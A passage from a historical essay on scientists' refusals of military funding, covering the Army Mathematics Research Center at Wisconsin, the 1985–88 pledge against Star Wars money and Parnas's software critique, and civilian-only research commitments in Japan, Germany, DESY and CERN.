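Here *a* measures how quickly one unit of the first force destroys enemy units, and *b* does the same for the second force. It follows that *ax*² − *by*² stays constant, so the first force wins if *ax*² is larger than *by*² at the start. Doubling the number of soldiers is therefore worth as much as making each four times as effective. If the soldiers can only fire into a general area, the losses also depend on how many targets are there, and numbers and effectiveness count equally. A planner needs good estimates of *a* and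 *b* to use the equations, and estimating them is a problem in statistics.

Howes kept coming back to the center. In 1971 he wrote a restricted-circulation paper called "GUEVARA, A Computerized Guerrilla Warfare Model", and that year the center's director, J. Barkley Rosser, gave him an approximation for an integral. In 1972 another mathematician suggested equations that might make a Lanchester model oscillate. Stephen Robinson, also of the center, showed Howes's office a new way to solve a problem about delaying an enemy and mentioned that a related model might help allocate weapons. The center also mailed Howes three of its reports, including one on the mathematics of predators and prey, which ecologists also study.

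This help was modest, and none of it proves that the center changed how the Army fought. Science for the People also read too much into some of it, for example when it took Howes's request for a report on an economic model as a sign that the United States was determined to manipulate whole economies to defeat guerrillas. But the reports disprove the claim that the center did only pure research, because they show that its mathematicians were answering questions from military planners, as their contract required.

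Readers would not have learned this from the center's papers, since the contract discouraged staff from mentioning possible military applications in papers, talks and press releases. Rosser once wrote a paper on the chance that an underground target would survive an intensive attack. Its figures were so close to the real military situation that he had to redo the calculations for ant hills pelted with rocks.

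### The center's defense

Karreman, a staff member, told the student newspaper, The Daily Cardinal (1969), that people could get his work only through the open literature. He also said that the Army's concern was "all artillery and small arms," not missiles or bombs. Robinson argued in 1973 that the center's research would be no different if a civilian agency took over the whole contract. Chandra told the 1986 panel that the Army had supported a large mathematics center at Wisconsin before NSF set up any of its own, and that the Pentagon saw such work as an investment in a subject it used. Chandra and Robinson (2005) later wrote a history of the center, *An uneasy alliance*.

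J. Ben Rosen, who left the staff in 1971, disagreed with Robinson. He told The Daily Cardinal that the source of the money affected appointments, and that the center chose people with military applications in mind and not, for example, ecology. Robinson and Rosen could both have been right, because mathematicians hired for their interests would not have needed to change those interests. As with the Stanford proposals, the Army could influence the research through selection and then leave people alone.

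Visitors seem to have had more freedom than permanent staff. The best evidence comes from the mathematician Chandler Davis, an opponent of military research, who wrote in *Mathematicians Challenge Military Funding* (1987) that many mathematicians spent a semester at the center, continuing the research they were already doing, "without doing an hour's worth of weapons-related work".

But a mathematician who did no weapons work could still produce methods that weapons planners used. In 1972 Science for the People picketed two of the center's conferences. T. C. Hu, a specialist in the mathematics of networks and co-chairman of one of them, laughed at the idea that his work had military uses. The protesters then searched a library and found seven recent studies from an Air Force program at Rand that treated the Ho Chi Minh trail as a network and examined how best to bomb it. Another participant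 told the protesters, "I am just ripping off the Army so that I can do my research." But the demographer Norman Ryder refused to attend because he knew about the center, and Stuart Dreyfus of Berkeley denounced the Army's sponsorship at the start of his talk.

In 1971 the center applied to NSF for funding for its whole operation. Robinson later admitted that the purpose was "to get the radicals off our backs". Science for the People dismissed the application as cosmetic because it would have left the Army contract and the permanent staff in place. NSF turned it down for lack of funds, so nobody found out whether the center's mathematicians would have chosen different problems with civilian funding.

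## The pledge to refuse Star Wars money, 1985 to 1988

The pledge to take no money from the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI) bound only the people who signed it, unlike Stanford's ban on classified research.

### A missile shield and an offer to universities

In March 1983 President Reagan called on scientists to make nuclear missiles "impotent and obsolete". Critics and newspapers called the plan Star Wars. The Pentagon set up the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI) Organization in 1984 and proposed to spend $26 billion on research and development over five years. Its planners wanted a defense in layers. Satellites and radar would track Soviet missiles from launch to re-entry, and lasers, particle beams and small homing rockets would attack them at each stage. Computers would have to tell warheads from decoys and assign weapons to targets, a task the planners called battle management.

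Officials and critics often had different goals in mind. Lieutenant Colonel Simon Worden, special assistant to SDI's director, complained that physicists wrongly thought the aim was a perfect defense. He wrote in the newsletter of the American Physical Society's Forum on Physics and Society (1986) that a defense could deter an attack by leaving the Soviet Union with no military reason to launch one. Congress's Office of Technology Assessment had concluded in September 1985 that the United States could soon protect some of its missiles, but that no defense could save nearly all Americans if the Soviet Union was determined to destroy many cities.

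On March 29, 1985, SDI's Innovative Science and Technology office, run by James Ionson, presented its plans to representatives of the universities it was recruiting, offering a "mission oriented, basic research program" in 17 areas. Scientists were to send in short "white papers", and the office would choose which ones deserved a full proposal. It would fund individual projects only for a brief introductory period, after which they had to join a larger program or consortium. The office soon received about 3,000 inquiries.

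This was basic research only in a loose sense. Vera Kistiakowsky, an MIT physicist, pointed out in the same newsletter that usefulness to SDI would count for more than scientific merit. The money came from category 6.3, advanced technology development, so a scientist who accepted only 6.1 money would have had to refuse it. SDI's memo of August 1985 and NSDD-189, issued a month later, treated university work as generally unclassified, but both allowed exceptions. The briefing paper suggested that the professors in charge, and possibly some graduate students, get security clearances.

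### Why the signers refused the money

Ionson had reportedly told the universities that academic participation would add "prestige and credibility" to SDI and influence Congress "to be more generous in funding the program". MIT's president, Paul Gray, protested publicly, saying "This university will not be so used", according to Physics Today's *Star Wars and the debate among physicists*.

In May 1985, David Wright, a postdoctoral researcher at Cornell, and Lisbeth Gronlund, a graduate student there, started a campaign against SDI grants. In mid-June they began asking professors to sign a petition. John Kogut and Michael Weissman started another petition at the University of Illinois, and the organizers later merged the two. In the merged text, which the American Physical Society reprints, the signers called SDI "ill conceived and dangerous" and promised "neither to solicit nor accept SDI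 funds". They argued that anyone who took part in SDI would lend their institution's name to "a program of dubious scientific validity" just when SDI's officials wanted prestigious institutions to help win votes in Congress.

When Norbert Wiener refused to send a paper to a missile engineer in 1947, he knew the engineer could get it from the government. The scientists who signed the SDI pledge, by contrast, were withholding their endorsement, which nobody else could give for them. David Mermin, a Cornell physicist, told Physics Today that every application for SDI money carried an "implicit scientific endorsement" that no disclaimers could neutralize.

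The universities relied on disclaimers. MIT declared that its professors' participation did not mean the institute endorsed the program. Cornell required applicants to tell SDI that the university did not permit classified research or let sponsors use its name in publicity. Kistiakowsky thought such statements did little, because a university signs the contracts, provides the space and collects overhead payments.

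*Discursive Choices*, a study of the boycott, describes how the scientists moved between scientific and political arguments. It argues that they challenged military research on campus while shaping a public identity that fitted existing institutions. Eight members of Berkeley's computer science division, including the theorists Richard Karp and Manuel Blum, used both kinds of argument in their own refusal. In the *Statement on Star Wars, UC Berkeley CS Division, 1985*, they wrote that a reliable defense of the population was not technically feasible in the foreseeable future, and that a more limited defense would escalate the arms race.

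The pledge did not cover other military programs, such as DARPA's Strategic Computing program, which paid for AI research. But the armed services and DARPA ran most of SDI's research, and SDI had taken over some projects that other agencies had started. A signer might therefore have had to ask whether money from a familiar sponsor was SDI money.

### Who signed

The pledge spread fastest among physicists. By the end of September 1985, 53 of the 73 physics professors at Illinois had signed, according to *Physics Today*. At Princeton, 42 of 56 faculty members and senior researchers in physics and 25 of 42 in mathematics had signed by October, according to the Reuter report *Scientists vow to spurn 'star wars'*.

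On May 13, 1986, the organizers announced that 3,700 faculty members and 2,800 graduate students had signed, including majorities in 59 physics research departments, as Physics Today's *APS and Academy members polled on SDI; physicists mobilize* reported. The signers included several Nobel laureates, such as Steven Weinberg and Philip Anderson. According to a September 1986 report reprinted in Optics & Photonics News' *30, 20 and 10 Years Ago in OPN*, 57 percent of professors in the country's top 20 physics departments had signed.

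The share of all eligible scientists who signed is unclear. The 57 percent figure covers only elite physics departments, but SDI also wanted chemists, computer scientists and engineers, in industry and at universities. Worden said that only a small percentage of people in the technical and engineering communities had signed. He was surely right, because the 6,500 signers were a tiny fraction of the country's scientists and engineers, but most scientists and engineers would never have applied for a university grant from SDI.

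The Union of Concerned Scientists, which opposed SDI, paid a polling firm to interview 549 physicists chosen at random from the American Physical Society's directory. They called SDI a step in the wrong direction by 54 to 29 percent and opposed deploying it by 62 to 23 percent, but favored basic laboratory research on it by 77 to 21 percent. The pledge's signers had gone further than most physicists, who opposed the weapon but not the research. The difference makes sense if the signers worried less about the research itself than about what Congress would infer from it.

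A second poll was more lopsided but is much weaker evidence. William Shurcliff, a retired Harvard physicist, wrote to all 1,505 members of the National Academy of Sciences living in the United States and told them in the first sentence of his letter that SDI was "doomed to failure". Of the 530 who replied, 461 opposed SDI and 20 supported it.

Some signers had little to lose, since a particle theorist had little chance of an SDI contract. Others gave something up. Elliott Lieb, one of the Princeton organizers, expected refusing the money would probably hurt individual researchers. The best candidates for SDI money were in other departments. The head of electrical engineering at Cornell estimated that a fifth to a quarter of the department's faculty had some interest in SDI contracts, especially those working on microwaves, electronic devices and particle beams. The petition had made less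 headway among engineers at Illinois than at Cornell.

Scientists at industrial and government laboratories had no practical way to join the pledge, because they usually had little control over who paid for their work and signing might have meant promising to resign. Anderson and about a dozen others instead wrote an open letter asking Congress to limit SDI to exploratory research. More than 2,000 current and former laboratory scientists and engineers had signed it by October 1986, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Scientists lining up for and against Reagan's 'star wars'*.

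### David Parnas and the software that nobody could test

Critics of the pledge complained that physicists were judging a secret program from the outside, but the computer scientist David Parnas had been on the inside. In May 1985 the SDI Organization asked him to join a panel on computing for battle management at $1,000 a day, Parnas (1988) recalls in *SDI*. He had a security clearance, had advised the Navy since 1972, and had no objection to weapons research. On June 28 he resigned and submitted eight short essays on why the software could not be trusted. His was the first known resignation by a scientist whom SDI had hired, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Doubting Consultant Quits 'Star Wars' Panel*.

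The essays in *Software Aspects of Strategic Defense Systems* (Parnas, 1985) begin with the difference between software and other engineered products. A small change in the load on a bridge has a small effect, so engineers who have tested it with ten tons can be confident that it will hold nine. A program, by contrast, can be in an enormous number of separate states, and its behavior in one may reveal nothing about its behavior in the next. Computer chips also have many states, but unlike software, they repeat the same small circuits, which engineers can test completely.

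Programmers deal with errors by testing software in realistic conditions and repairing it in use. Parnas wrote that the Navy flew programmers to its ships by helicopter, and that debugging notes covered the walls of trucks that had carried computers in Vietnam. SDI's programmers could do neither, because nobody could stage a realistic nuclear attack as a test, and a real one would end before anyone could fix a mistake. They would also have to write the software without knowing what Soviet missiles and decoys looked like, and the Soviet Union could change both before an attack. Nor could they know which sensors, weapons and communication links would still be working. Parnas also expected the program to be far larger than any ever attempted.

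Parnas then considered possible remedies, including artificial intelligence. Many AI programs of the time followed rules of thumb taken from human experts. He thought these programs were dangerous, because programmers kept adding rules for cases the old ones had missed until nobody could predict what the program would do. SDI also needed computers to distinguish warheads from decoys in flight, and he doubted that there were any human experts to copy. Mathematical proof would not help either. The proofs Parnas had seen covered programs of well under 500 lines, and a proof shows only that a program meets its specification. Even with more powerful methods of proof, nobody could write a reliable specification for an attack whose details the enemy would choose.

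Other panel members thought he had reached a conclusion too quickly about a system nobody had designed yet, since the panel's job was to find problems and try to solve them. Worden proposed dividing the work. A central computer would give broad instructions to smaller ones that ran parts of the battle largely on their own, much as a general directs field commanders. This would make each program simpler, but it would not let anyone test the whole system.

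In December 1985 Parnas told a congressional committee that the United States could have no confidence the software would ever work, according to *Scientist Assails 'Star Wars' Plan* (Gordon, 1985). His argument is very strong against a shield that a country would rely on to protect its cities. It is weaker against Worden's version, because a defense that might work could still make a Soviet planner hesitate.

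Parnas's last essay addressed a reason for taking the money that he had heard from several people, who knew the software could not be built but thought the project would pay for good research. He asked whether this was honest toward the public, which was paying for a defense, but left that question to others. He argued that the research would be poor as well. In his experience, the Pentagon officials who chose software projects were seldom successful researchers or system builders. He thought SDI was worse, because its managers were too busy promoting the program to judge the research, and every member of his panel stood to profit if it continued. He concluded that any good research in SDI must have uses outside it, and that teams of scientists and engineers should manage that research as part of a broader program.

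### Academic freedom and peer pressure

Jack Ruina, an MIT engineer who had directed ARPA in the early 1960s, shared the signers' concern about SDI but opposed their method. In his February 1987 essay *SDI Boycott Violates Academic Freedom*, he accepted that most critics were not asking universities to take a political position, but said they were asking their colleagues to take one. Professors depend on one another's judgment for publication, grants and promotion, and Ruina thought it harmful for colleagues to extend that judgment from the quality of research to "what cause is just".

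In *SDI Threatens More Than Academic Freedom*, Philip Siekevitz agreed with Ruina that pressure could harm universities but objected that Ruina had described only one side's pressure. He argued that politicians had chosen to fund SDI, and that scientists were free to turn the money down and tell others why. He also argued that academic integrity mattered less than the danger of an uncontrolled nuclear arms race. That last argument is risky, because people on any side of a serious question could use it to excuse almost any pressure.

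The signers of the pledge asked scientists for promises and did not try to change university rules. Some critics at Cornell had first wanted to ban SDI research from the campus, but they dropped the idea because they came to see that it would set a dangerous precedent, according to Joseph Ballantyne, the university's vice president for research. MIT's provost, Francis Low, said the same academic freedom protected both professors who spoke out on public issues and those who chose controversial research, provided that the research was open and suitable for a university. By that standard, the pledge was an exercise of academic freedom.

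Ruina still had a point about people with less power. An untenured physicist at Illinois who wanted SDI money would have known that nearly three quarters of the department had promised to refuse it, and that some of those colleagues would probably vote on the physicist's tenure. Ballantyne saw no real threat to scientists who wanted to do SDI work, but he was more likely to hear about open conflicts than about a proposal that a nervous assistant professor had decided not to send.

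The Pentagon could also put pressure on scientists. At his Senate confirmation hearing in July 1985, Donald Hicks, who became the Pentagon's head of research, said he was "not particularly interested" in department money going to outspoken critics of its aims, "even for basic research". Scientists who signed the pledge might therefore have risked losing grants unrelated to SDI.

Other opponents thought the signers were wrong or premature. In *A Disquieting Refusal*, a dissenting editorial at Harvard, Nolan (1985) found it odd for members of a profession that had put a man on the moon to call a technical goal impossible. The comparison fails because nobody was taking countermeasures against the moon landing, while 83 percent of the physicists in the poll thought the Soviet Union could develop effective ones against SDI. Arno Penzias, a Nobel laureate at Bell Labs, objected more carefully.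 He refused to sign a separate statement against SDI because he had not studied the program, and he thought scientists should wait for the evidence. But the signers were being asked for their support immediately, and they thought accepting the money would also mean taking a side.

Supporters of SDI formed the Science and Engineering Committee for a Secure World, led by Frederick Seitz of Rockefeller University. About 90 scientists had joined by May 1986, half of them physicists, including John Wheeler and Harold Agnew, a former director of Los Alamos. The committee's spokesman, Martin Hoffert of New York University, said thousands of others agreed. He complained that SDI had become a question of "how liberal you are or how conservative you are". But politics alone cannot explain the physicists' opposition, since 47 percent of those in the poll approved of Reagan's overall performance.

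The conservative Heritage Foundation argued that scientists who opposed SDI would "be left behind" while others made progress. The signers could not prevent others from taking the money, but Kogut hoped only to slow SDI's growth long enough for Congress to reassess it. He expected that Congress would then end the program.

### The pledge and SDI's budget

The pledge did not leave SDI short of willing researchers. GAO's *Strategic Defense Initiative Program* (1986) counted 66 SDI contracts with educational institutions in the available data for fiscal 1985, or about one for every 45 inquiries. The contracts were worth $18.6 million, or 1.9 percent of the spending that GAO could classify. Most of that money was committed before the pledge had spread, so the low figure is not evidence that the pledge worked, but it does show that universities mattered little to SDI's technical work. The Innovative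 Science and Technology office's budget then grew from $28 million in fiscal 1985 to $111 million in fiscal 1986, although the 1986 figure included $20 million for small businesses and $15 million for research on medical uses of lasers.

SDI as a whole also kept growing. The figures below come from the Congressional Budget Office.

| Fiscal year | SDI funds in the Pentagon budget, billions of dollars | Growth after inflation | Share of Pentagon research and development |
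|---|---|---|---|
| 1984 | 1.0 | | 3.7% |
| 1985 | 1.4 | 36% | 4.5% |
| 1986 | 2.7 | 85% | 8.0% |
| 1987 | 3.2 | 17% | 8.7% |

Congress gave Reagan less than he wanted for SDI. He asked for $3.7 billion for fiscal 1986, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Panel Votes $2.5 Billion for 'Star Wars' Research*, and got about a quarter less. In August 1986 the House voted 239 to 176 to cut its authorization for the next year from $3.4 billion to $2.85 billion, according to Voteview's *Key Vote 99th Congress > House > Vote 739*. The Los Angeles Times' *President Demands That Congress Keep 'Star Wars' Alive* reported in March 1988 that Reagan blamed such cuts for delaying SDI by one to two years.

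Congress had reasons for these cuts unrelated to the pledge. The federal deficit was large, and SDI was slow to spend its money. Five months into fiscal 1985 it had spent only $34.5 million of almost $1.4 billion, making it an easy target for opponents, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Program's Foes Seek to Cut 1986 Appropriation*. Members also had their own technical advice. In 1986 aides to three Democratic senators interviewed more than 75 people involved in SDI and found nothing to justify its officials' claims of "incredible" progress, William Sweet reported in Physics Today.

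The American Physical Society's study of laser and particle-beam weapons probably did more for the scientific case against Star Wars than any petition. Nicolaas Bloembergen, a leader in nonlinear optics, and Kumar Patel of Bell Labs co-chaired the study. It was well under way by July 1985, so the pledge did not cause it. The panel concluded in 1987 that scientists knew too little to judge whether such weapons could ever work as part of a missile defense, according to The Scientist's *Physicists Question SDI Weapons*. That conclusion was more cautious than the signers' but harder to dismiss as politics.

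The pledge's most plausible effect was to weaken SDI's claim to have scientists' support. Ionson had wanted the universities' prestige, and by 1986 any member of Congress could learn that most professors in the best physics departments had refused his money. Relations were so bad that two SDI officials did not appear at an evening session of the American Physical Society's meeting that April. Worden said it had looked like "an occasion to beat up on SDI". The House vote came three months after the organizers announced their totals, so the pledge may have won some votes, but the technical reports and the deficit may have too. When Ionson left in 1988, a reporter asked him whether his office had been founded partly to win support on campus, and he called the idea "garbage, absolute garbage", according to Charles's *Low Profile for SDI Work on Campus*.

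The pledge could do little about which problems scientists chose to study. Kistiakowsky had warned that SDI was concentrating money in a few areas while support for other basic research fell by about 8 percent between fiscal 1985 and 1986. She expected graduate students to move into the funded areas and leave with training mainly useful for weapons work. By then some physics graduates were already complaining that they had trouble finding jobs outside defense. The pledge kept the signers' groups out of SDI, but other researchers could still take the money. At Cornell, where the campaign had begun, the electrical engineer J. R. Shealy was using SDI money to study how to grow semiconductor crystals.

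## Civilian-only research in Japan and Germany

The pledge against the Strategic Defense Initiative covered only one program. In Japan and Germany, the main aggressors of the Second World War, scientists and universities renounced military research altogether. Some of these commitments have lasted more than seventy years. One is unusually easy to test because Japan's Defense Ministry publishes how many applications for research funding it receives from universities.

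### Three statements by the Science Council of Japan

In 1949 the Japanese government established the Science Council of Japan, a national academy that advises it and represents Japanese scientists abroad. *Science for Society, Yes, but How?* (Odanaka, 2025) traces the council's commitment to peace to remorse over scientists' part in preparing for and fighting the war. In 1950 the council declared that it would never take part in research for war purposes, and it issued a similar statement in 1967 (Altmann, Amaldi et al., 2025, *Science for Peace and the need for Civil Clauses at universities*).

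The council could not enforce either statement. Other bodies hand out Japan's research grants, so a university that ignored the council risked little more than its peers' disapproval. The statements were not directly tested for decades, because the Defense Ministry did not fund university research projects itself.

Japan's Defense Ministry started the National Security Technology Research Promotion fund in 2015, and its Acquisition, Technology and Logistics Agency (ATLA) runs it. Asonuma (2015), an ATLA official, explained in *A New Mechanism for the Defense Ministry to Take In Dual-Use Technology* that the boundary between civilian and defense technology was blurring and that the ministry wanted an efficient way to bring in good dual-use work. The fund started with ¥300 million (about $2.7 million), according to The Japan Times (2017).

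Each year the ministry publishes a list of themes, researchers propose projects, and outside experts choose among them. The ministry calls the work basic research, but in its leaflet *Guide to the National Security Technology Research Promotion Program* it excludes purely academic research that seeks only the truth, and says the aim is to secure Japan's technological superiority. Like the Pentagon, the ministry can have a military purpose for funding research even when the scientist doing it has none.

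In March 2017 the council reaffirmed its two earlier commitments and said the fund had many problems due to "governmental interventions into research". It asked the government to put more money into civilian fields where scientists could direct their own work and publish freely.

In its *Application Guidelines* for fiscal 2026, the ministry promises that its staff will not interfere in the content of research and that it will not restrict publication. The council's objection can still hold, because the ministry chooses the themes before anyone applies. The Pentagon influenced research at Stanford in much the same way, by selecting proposals and then leaving the professors alone.

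### Applications as a test of the 2017 statement

The table shows the number of applications from universities, a group that usually includes technical colleges and shared research institutes. The ministry published the figures in its *Summary of Applications* for fiscal 2016, 2017 and 2019 and in a notice of May 2025. Those for 2023 and 2024 come from Asia Education Review and from *Applications Surge for Japanese "Military Research" Funding* (2026), in which the Russian state outlet Sputnik summarizes a report by the Japanese news agency Kyodo. The 2026 counts come from J-CAST News's *Defense Minister Koizumi Welcomes Surge in University Applications* (2026). The budgets come from the ministry's *Overview* of the program, except the 2026 figure, which is from Kyodo.

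| Fiscal year | Budget, billions of yen | All applications | From universities | Universities' share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 0.6 | 44 | 23 | 52% |
| 2017 | 11.0 | 104 | 22 | 21% |
| 2019 | 10.1 | 57 | 8 | 14% |
| 2023 | 11.2 | about 100 | 23 | about a fifth |
| 2024 | 10.4 | 203 | 44 | 22% |
| 2025 | 11.4 | 340 | 123 | 36% |
| 2026 | 12.9 | 560 | 291 | 52% |

Universities submitted about ten applications a year from 2018 until the number began to rise in 2023. The council's statement seems to have caused the fall after 2017, and many observers think it did. Kim's *Not Conducting War Technology Research*, a Korean summary of a 2022 report in Nature, says that many universities decided not to apply after the statement. According to Japan Press Weekly (2019), the astrophysicist Satoru Ikeuchi, a critic of military research, gave the council some of the credit for the fall. He added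 that some institutions had become habitual applicants and compared their reliance on the money to drug addiction.

The council's statement may not explain the whole decline in university applications. Applications from companies and public research institutes also fell between 2017 and 2019, from 82 to 49, or 40 percent, while those from universities fell by 64 percent. If university applications had also fallen by 40 percent, there would have been about 13 in 2019 instead of 8. Total applications had already dropped from 109 to 44 in the fund's second year, before the council commented on it.

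The better evidence that the council's statement had an effect comes from 2017, when the ministry had just increased the fund's budget eighteenfold. Applications from companies rose from 10 to 55 and those from public institutes from 11 to 27, while those from universities, which were then arguing about the fund, fell from 23 to 22. Some of the new money was for large projects that suited companies, but companies and public institutes also applied for many more of the small ones. The statement and the debate around it probably kept university applications from rising too, but the ministry still found people to do the research.

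### Why universities came back

In fiscal 2026 the ministry chose 47 projects, 30 of them led by universities. Eleven universities received funding for the first time, including Nagoya, Osaka and Keio. Shinjiro Koizumi, the defense minister, said academia's attitude to defense had "clearly changed".

The council softened its position in July 2022, when it said it was "unrealistic" to separate technologies that could serve defense from those that could not. Universities' applications doubled in the next fiscal year. Russia had invaded Ukraine five months before the statement, and Japan's ruling party had promised to double defense spending, so the effects of the statement are hard to separate from those of the war. Asia Education Review calls the statement a reversal, but it concerned technologies, while the council's objection in 2017 had been to the ministry's role in research. Tatsujiro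 Suzuki, who wrote the Japanese part of Altmann and colleagues' paper, considered the spirit of the old pledges still alive in 2025.

Until 2025, scientists did the research under contract to the ministry, which universities said made them reluctant to apply. That year the ministry added a ¥1 billion scheme that subsidizes projects the researchers run themselves. In 2026 it opened the fund to medicine and biomedical engineering, including trauma care and post-traumatic stress. Medical research became the largest category, with 11 of the 47 awards, and 14 awards were subsidies. Some of the increase therefore came from scientists who might never have considered a project on radar or explosives. A ministry official attributed the increase to better publicity.

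University finances are the other common explanation. Times Higher Education's *Japanese universities ‘cautiously commit’ to defence research* (2026) points to financial pressures as well as geopolitical instability. According to a column by the company TIMEWELL, Japan's main competitive grants for academic research grew from ¥117.9 billion in fiscal 1998 to ¥247.9 billion in fiscal 2026, while the operating grants that universities use for their running costs declined. Professors have a greater need for outside grants when they get less support from their university.

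This can explain why universities were open to persuasion, but not the timing. Operating grants were already under pressure in the years when universities sent in only ten applications. The big jump in applications came in 2026, when the education and science ministry's proposed budget grew by 6.7 percent, its largest increase ever, according to JST's *FY2026 Budget Approved* (2026). The subsidy scheme, the medical themes and the changed mood after 2022 fit the timing better.

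The fund's budget still equals only about 5 percent of the main competitive grants, too little to redirect Japanese science as a whole. But the government has other ways to fund dual-use work, including ¥500 billion for research under an economic security law it began to enforce in 2022. The political philosopher Atsushi Sugita argued that year that some important fields will inevitably be neglected when public policy determines where the money goes.

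Opponents are still protesting the awards. Shimbun Akahata (2026), the Japanese Communist Party's newspaper, responded to the latest ones with an editorial titled *Stop the Military Mobilization That Deceives Researchers*. Campaigners in Nagoya rallied against Nagoya University's award for next-generation communications, according to China National Radio (2026), a state broadcaster with its own interest in Japanese rearmament. Junnosuke Yasukawa, an emeritus professor at the university, told the broadcaster that the university's Peace Charter had never acknowledged the university's part in Japan's war, and that this weak reckoning with the past was why it had ended up taking the money.

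### A new law for the council and new bases for defense research

The Science Council will have less independence if it wants to object again. In June 2025 the Diet, Japan's parliament, passed a law that changes the council from a government institution into a special corporation in October 2026. The ruling party had proposed the change in December 2020, arguing that the council should be independent, like academies in other rich countries, and should give the government more useful advice.

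Odanaka, an officer of the council, argues that the law does the opposite of what the party promised. The prime minister appoints the committee that evaluates the council's six-year plans and the auditors, who oversee its operations as well as its accounts. The treasury paid the council's expenses under the old law, but under the new one the government "may" subsidize them, in an amount it deems necessary. The government answers that somebody has to watch how a corporation spends public money, but its own advisers had thought that auditors could check only the accounts. Odanaka is less worried about the choice of members, because he expects that existing members will mostly continue to choose new ones.

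Six former presidents of the council protested when the law passed, according to Japan Press Weekly's *Ex-SCJ presidents call for national academy’s independence and autonomy to be guaranteed* (2025). One of them, Juichi Yamagiwa, feared that the committee choosing the new corporation's first members might reject candidates the prime minister disliked. The council can still deliberate on any important academic matter, so it could issue a fourth statement on military research, but it would be criticizing a government that evaluates its plans and decides its subsidy.

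The Japanese government has meanwhile made dual-use research part of its general science policy. Its five-year plan of March 2026 calls better dual-use technology "essential from the viewpoint of security and economic growth", according to Adnkronos' *Japan to Promote R&D for Dual-Use Goods Technology* (2026). On July 10 the government adopted a strategy to set up research bases outside universities by fiscal 2030, where scientists from many institutions would do defense-related work under security measures to prevent leaks, according to Jiji Press' *Japan Govt to Work with Industries, Academia on Dual-Use Tech* (2026). Hiru News reported that details were due by the end of the year, alongside revised national security documents.

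These bases would separate military from civilian research by location, as MIT and Stanford did when they gave up their laboratories. A university could keep its own campus civilian while its professors worked at the base. ATLA encourages the scientists it funds to publish, but a base built to prevent leaks would presumably restrict publication of some results, and free publication was one of the council's conditions in 2017.

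### German civil clauses

In Germany the commitment to civilian research began as an order from the occupying powers. Berlin's technical university had contributed to the V-2 rockets that Germany fired at London and Antwerp. When it reopened in 1946 as the Technical University of Berlin, the Allies banned it from military research. A British general, E. P. Nares, told the university that scientists and engineers had to use their knowledge responsibly and for peace. In 1991 the university's senate voluntarily reaffirmed the ban. Germany's second civilian-only clause, at the Karlsruhe nuclear research center in 1956, also came from outside pressure, because the Allies wanted to be sure that West Germany's nuclear research was peaceful.

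According to Altmann and colleagues, more than 70 German universities and research institutions now have a civil clause. Most adopted theirs after long discussions among professors, students and staff. At Frankfurt, students voted on the clause. In the early 2010s, protests against tuition fees grew into a wider argument about the purpose of research, and many students concluded that a university short of money was not truly free to refuse the military. The Academy of Media Arts Cologne adopted a clause in 2024, partly because the military uses the same media and AI tools that its students learn to design.

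Altmann and colleagues are scientists who campaign for civil clauses, so their account is sympathetic, but it shows that many clauses have little binding force. Some are part of a state law or a university's basic regulations, while others are voluntary declarations. Jürgen Scheffran of Hamburg University, one of the group, concedes that a clause cannot remove the military relevance of civilian research, and claims only that it raises the barriers to military work.

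A voluntary civil clause works only if someone at the university notices a doubtful contract, objects to it, and persuades a committee or the administration to reject it. A joint committee of Germany's main research funder, the DFG, and its national academy, the Leopoldina, prefers a softer arrangement in which an ethics commission at each institution advises scientists on dual-use questions. The committee considers civil clauses too narrow, because they cover only military research, and many dangerous results come from work with no military connection.

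The committee also saw a constitutional problem. Article 5 of Germany's constitution protects freedom of research, and a clause that forbids a professor to accept a lawful contract may violate it, depending on the clause's wording and legal status. The firmer a university makes its clause, the more open it is to legal challenge. Supporters of such clauses answer that freedom of research also means freedom from financial pressure to do military work. That is a reasonable basis for deciding which contracts a university signs as an institution, but a weaker justification for stopping a colleague who wants to do the research and is under no pressure.

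Germany's separation of universities from military research lasted a long time partly because that research could be done elsewhere. Since the mid-1950s, the defense ministry has funded work at institutions such as the Fraunhofer Society, a network of applied research institutes. The clauses therefore kept some campuses civilian without depriving the armed forces of research.

A 2024 Bavarian law pushes the state's universities to cooperate with the army and bans civil clauses, so they can no longer refuse military research as institutions. It is nearly the reverse of the Mansfield Amendment, in which the US Congress barred the military from paying for research without a military purpose. Anyone who objects to civil clauses because they interfere with academic freedom should be uneasy about this law too, since a legislature is telling universities what commitments they may make.

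### The dispute at DESY

DESY is a national physics laboratory in Hamburg that builds and runs particle accelerators. Scientists from many countries use powerful X-rays from one of its machines, PETRA III, to study the structure of materials and biological molecules. DESY's guiding principles commit it to research that is peaceful and serves civil society. In June 2024 its directors opened a discussion on whether to keep this restriction or allow military research. Opponents soon started a petition, and the national and international press covered the dispute.

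In Altmann and colleagues' paper, DESY physicist Alexander Glazov argues against the change, saying that military projects would require restricted access and secrecy at a laboratory built for open collaboration. They would also attract cyberattacks and, in a war, might make a site in the middle of a large city a legitimate target. Many physicists chose DESY because its work was not military, and they would have to leave or accept work they believed was wrong. Glazov thinks any expansion of military research should take place at dedicated facilities in less populated areas.

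He also warns that foreign partners would stop investing. His example is the European XFEL, a giant X-ray laser that DESY operates, for which Russia paid about 27 percent of the construction costs. The example is weak because the Russian partnership broke down over the invasion of Ukraine while DESY was still purely civilian. DESY itself banned its scientists from publishing jointly with Russian institutions. The risk is more serious with partners whose rules forbid contact with military research, and the most important of these is CERN.

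### CERN's treaty rule

CERN, the European particle physics laboratory near Geneva, has a stronger commitment to civilian research than any German university. Its founding convention, from the early 1950s, states that the laboratory "shall have no concern with work for military requirements" and must publish its results or make them generally available. Member states accept both rules when they join, so neither a director nor a single government can drop them.

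John Ellis, a theoretical physicist at King's College London who has long worked with CERN, describes how it applies the rule. Agreements with non-member countries require them to use the results only for non-military purposes. CERN also vets institutions that want to collaborate. On one visit that Ellis joined, talks turned chilly and ended early after the hosts revealed that they worked on military lasers. Another potential collaboration failed when CERN found that the institute worked on ballistic missiles. Ellis names neither the institutes nor the countries, so nobody can check these stories, but they describe CERN examining partners and turning them down, and most German clauses lack evidence of this kind.

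About 12,000 outside researchers from more than 100 countries use CERN, and Ellis admits that it is difficult to make sure they all respect its peaceful mission. CERN also works with some institutions that do military research, as long as the military groups are kept separate from their civilian colleagues. In practice, the treaty controls which groups may take part but leaves their employers free to do weapons work in other groups.

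Ellis thinks DESY's collaboration with CERN could perhaps survive if DESY kept its military projects separate. He still opposes the idea because he fears a divided campus would irreversibly change the laboratory's character.

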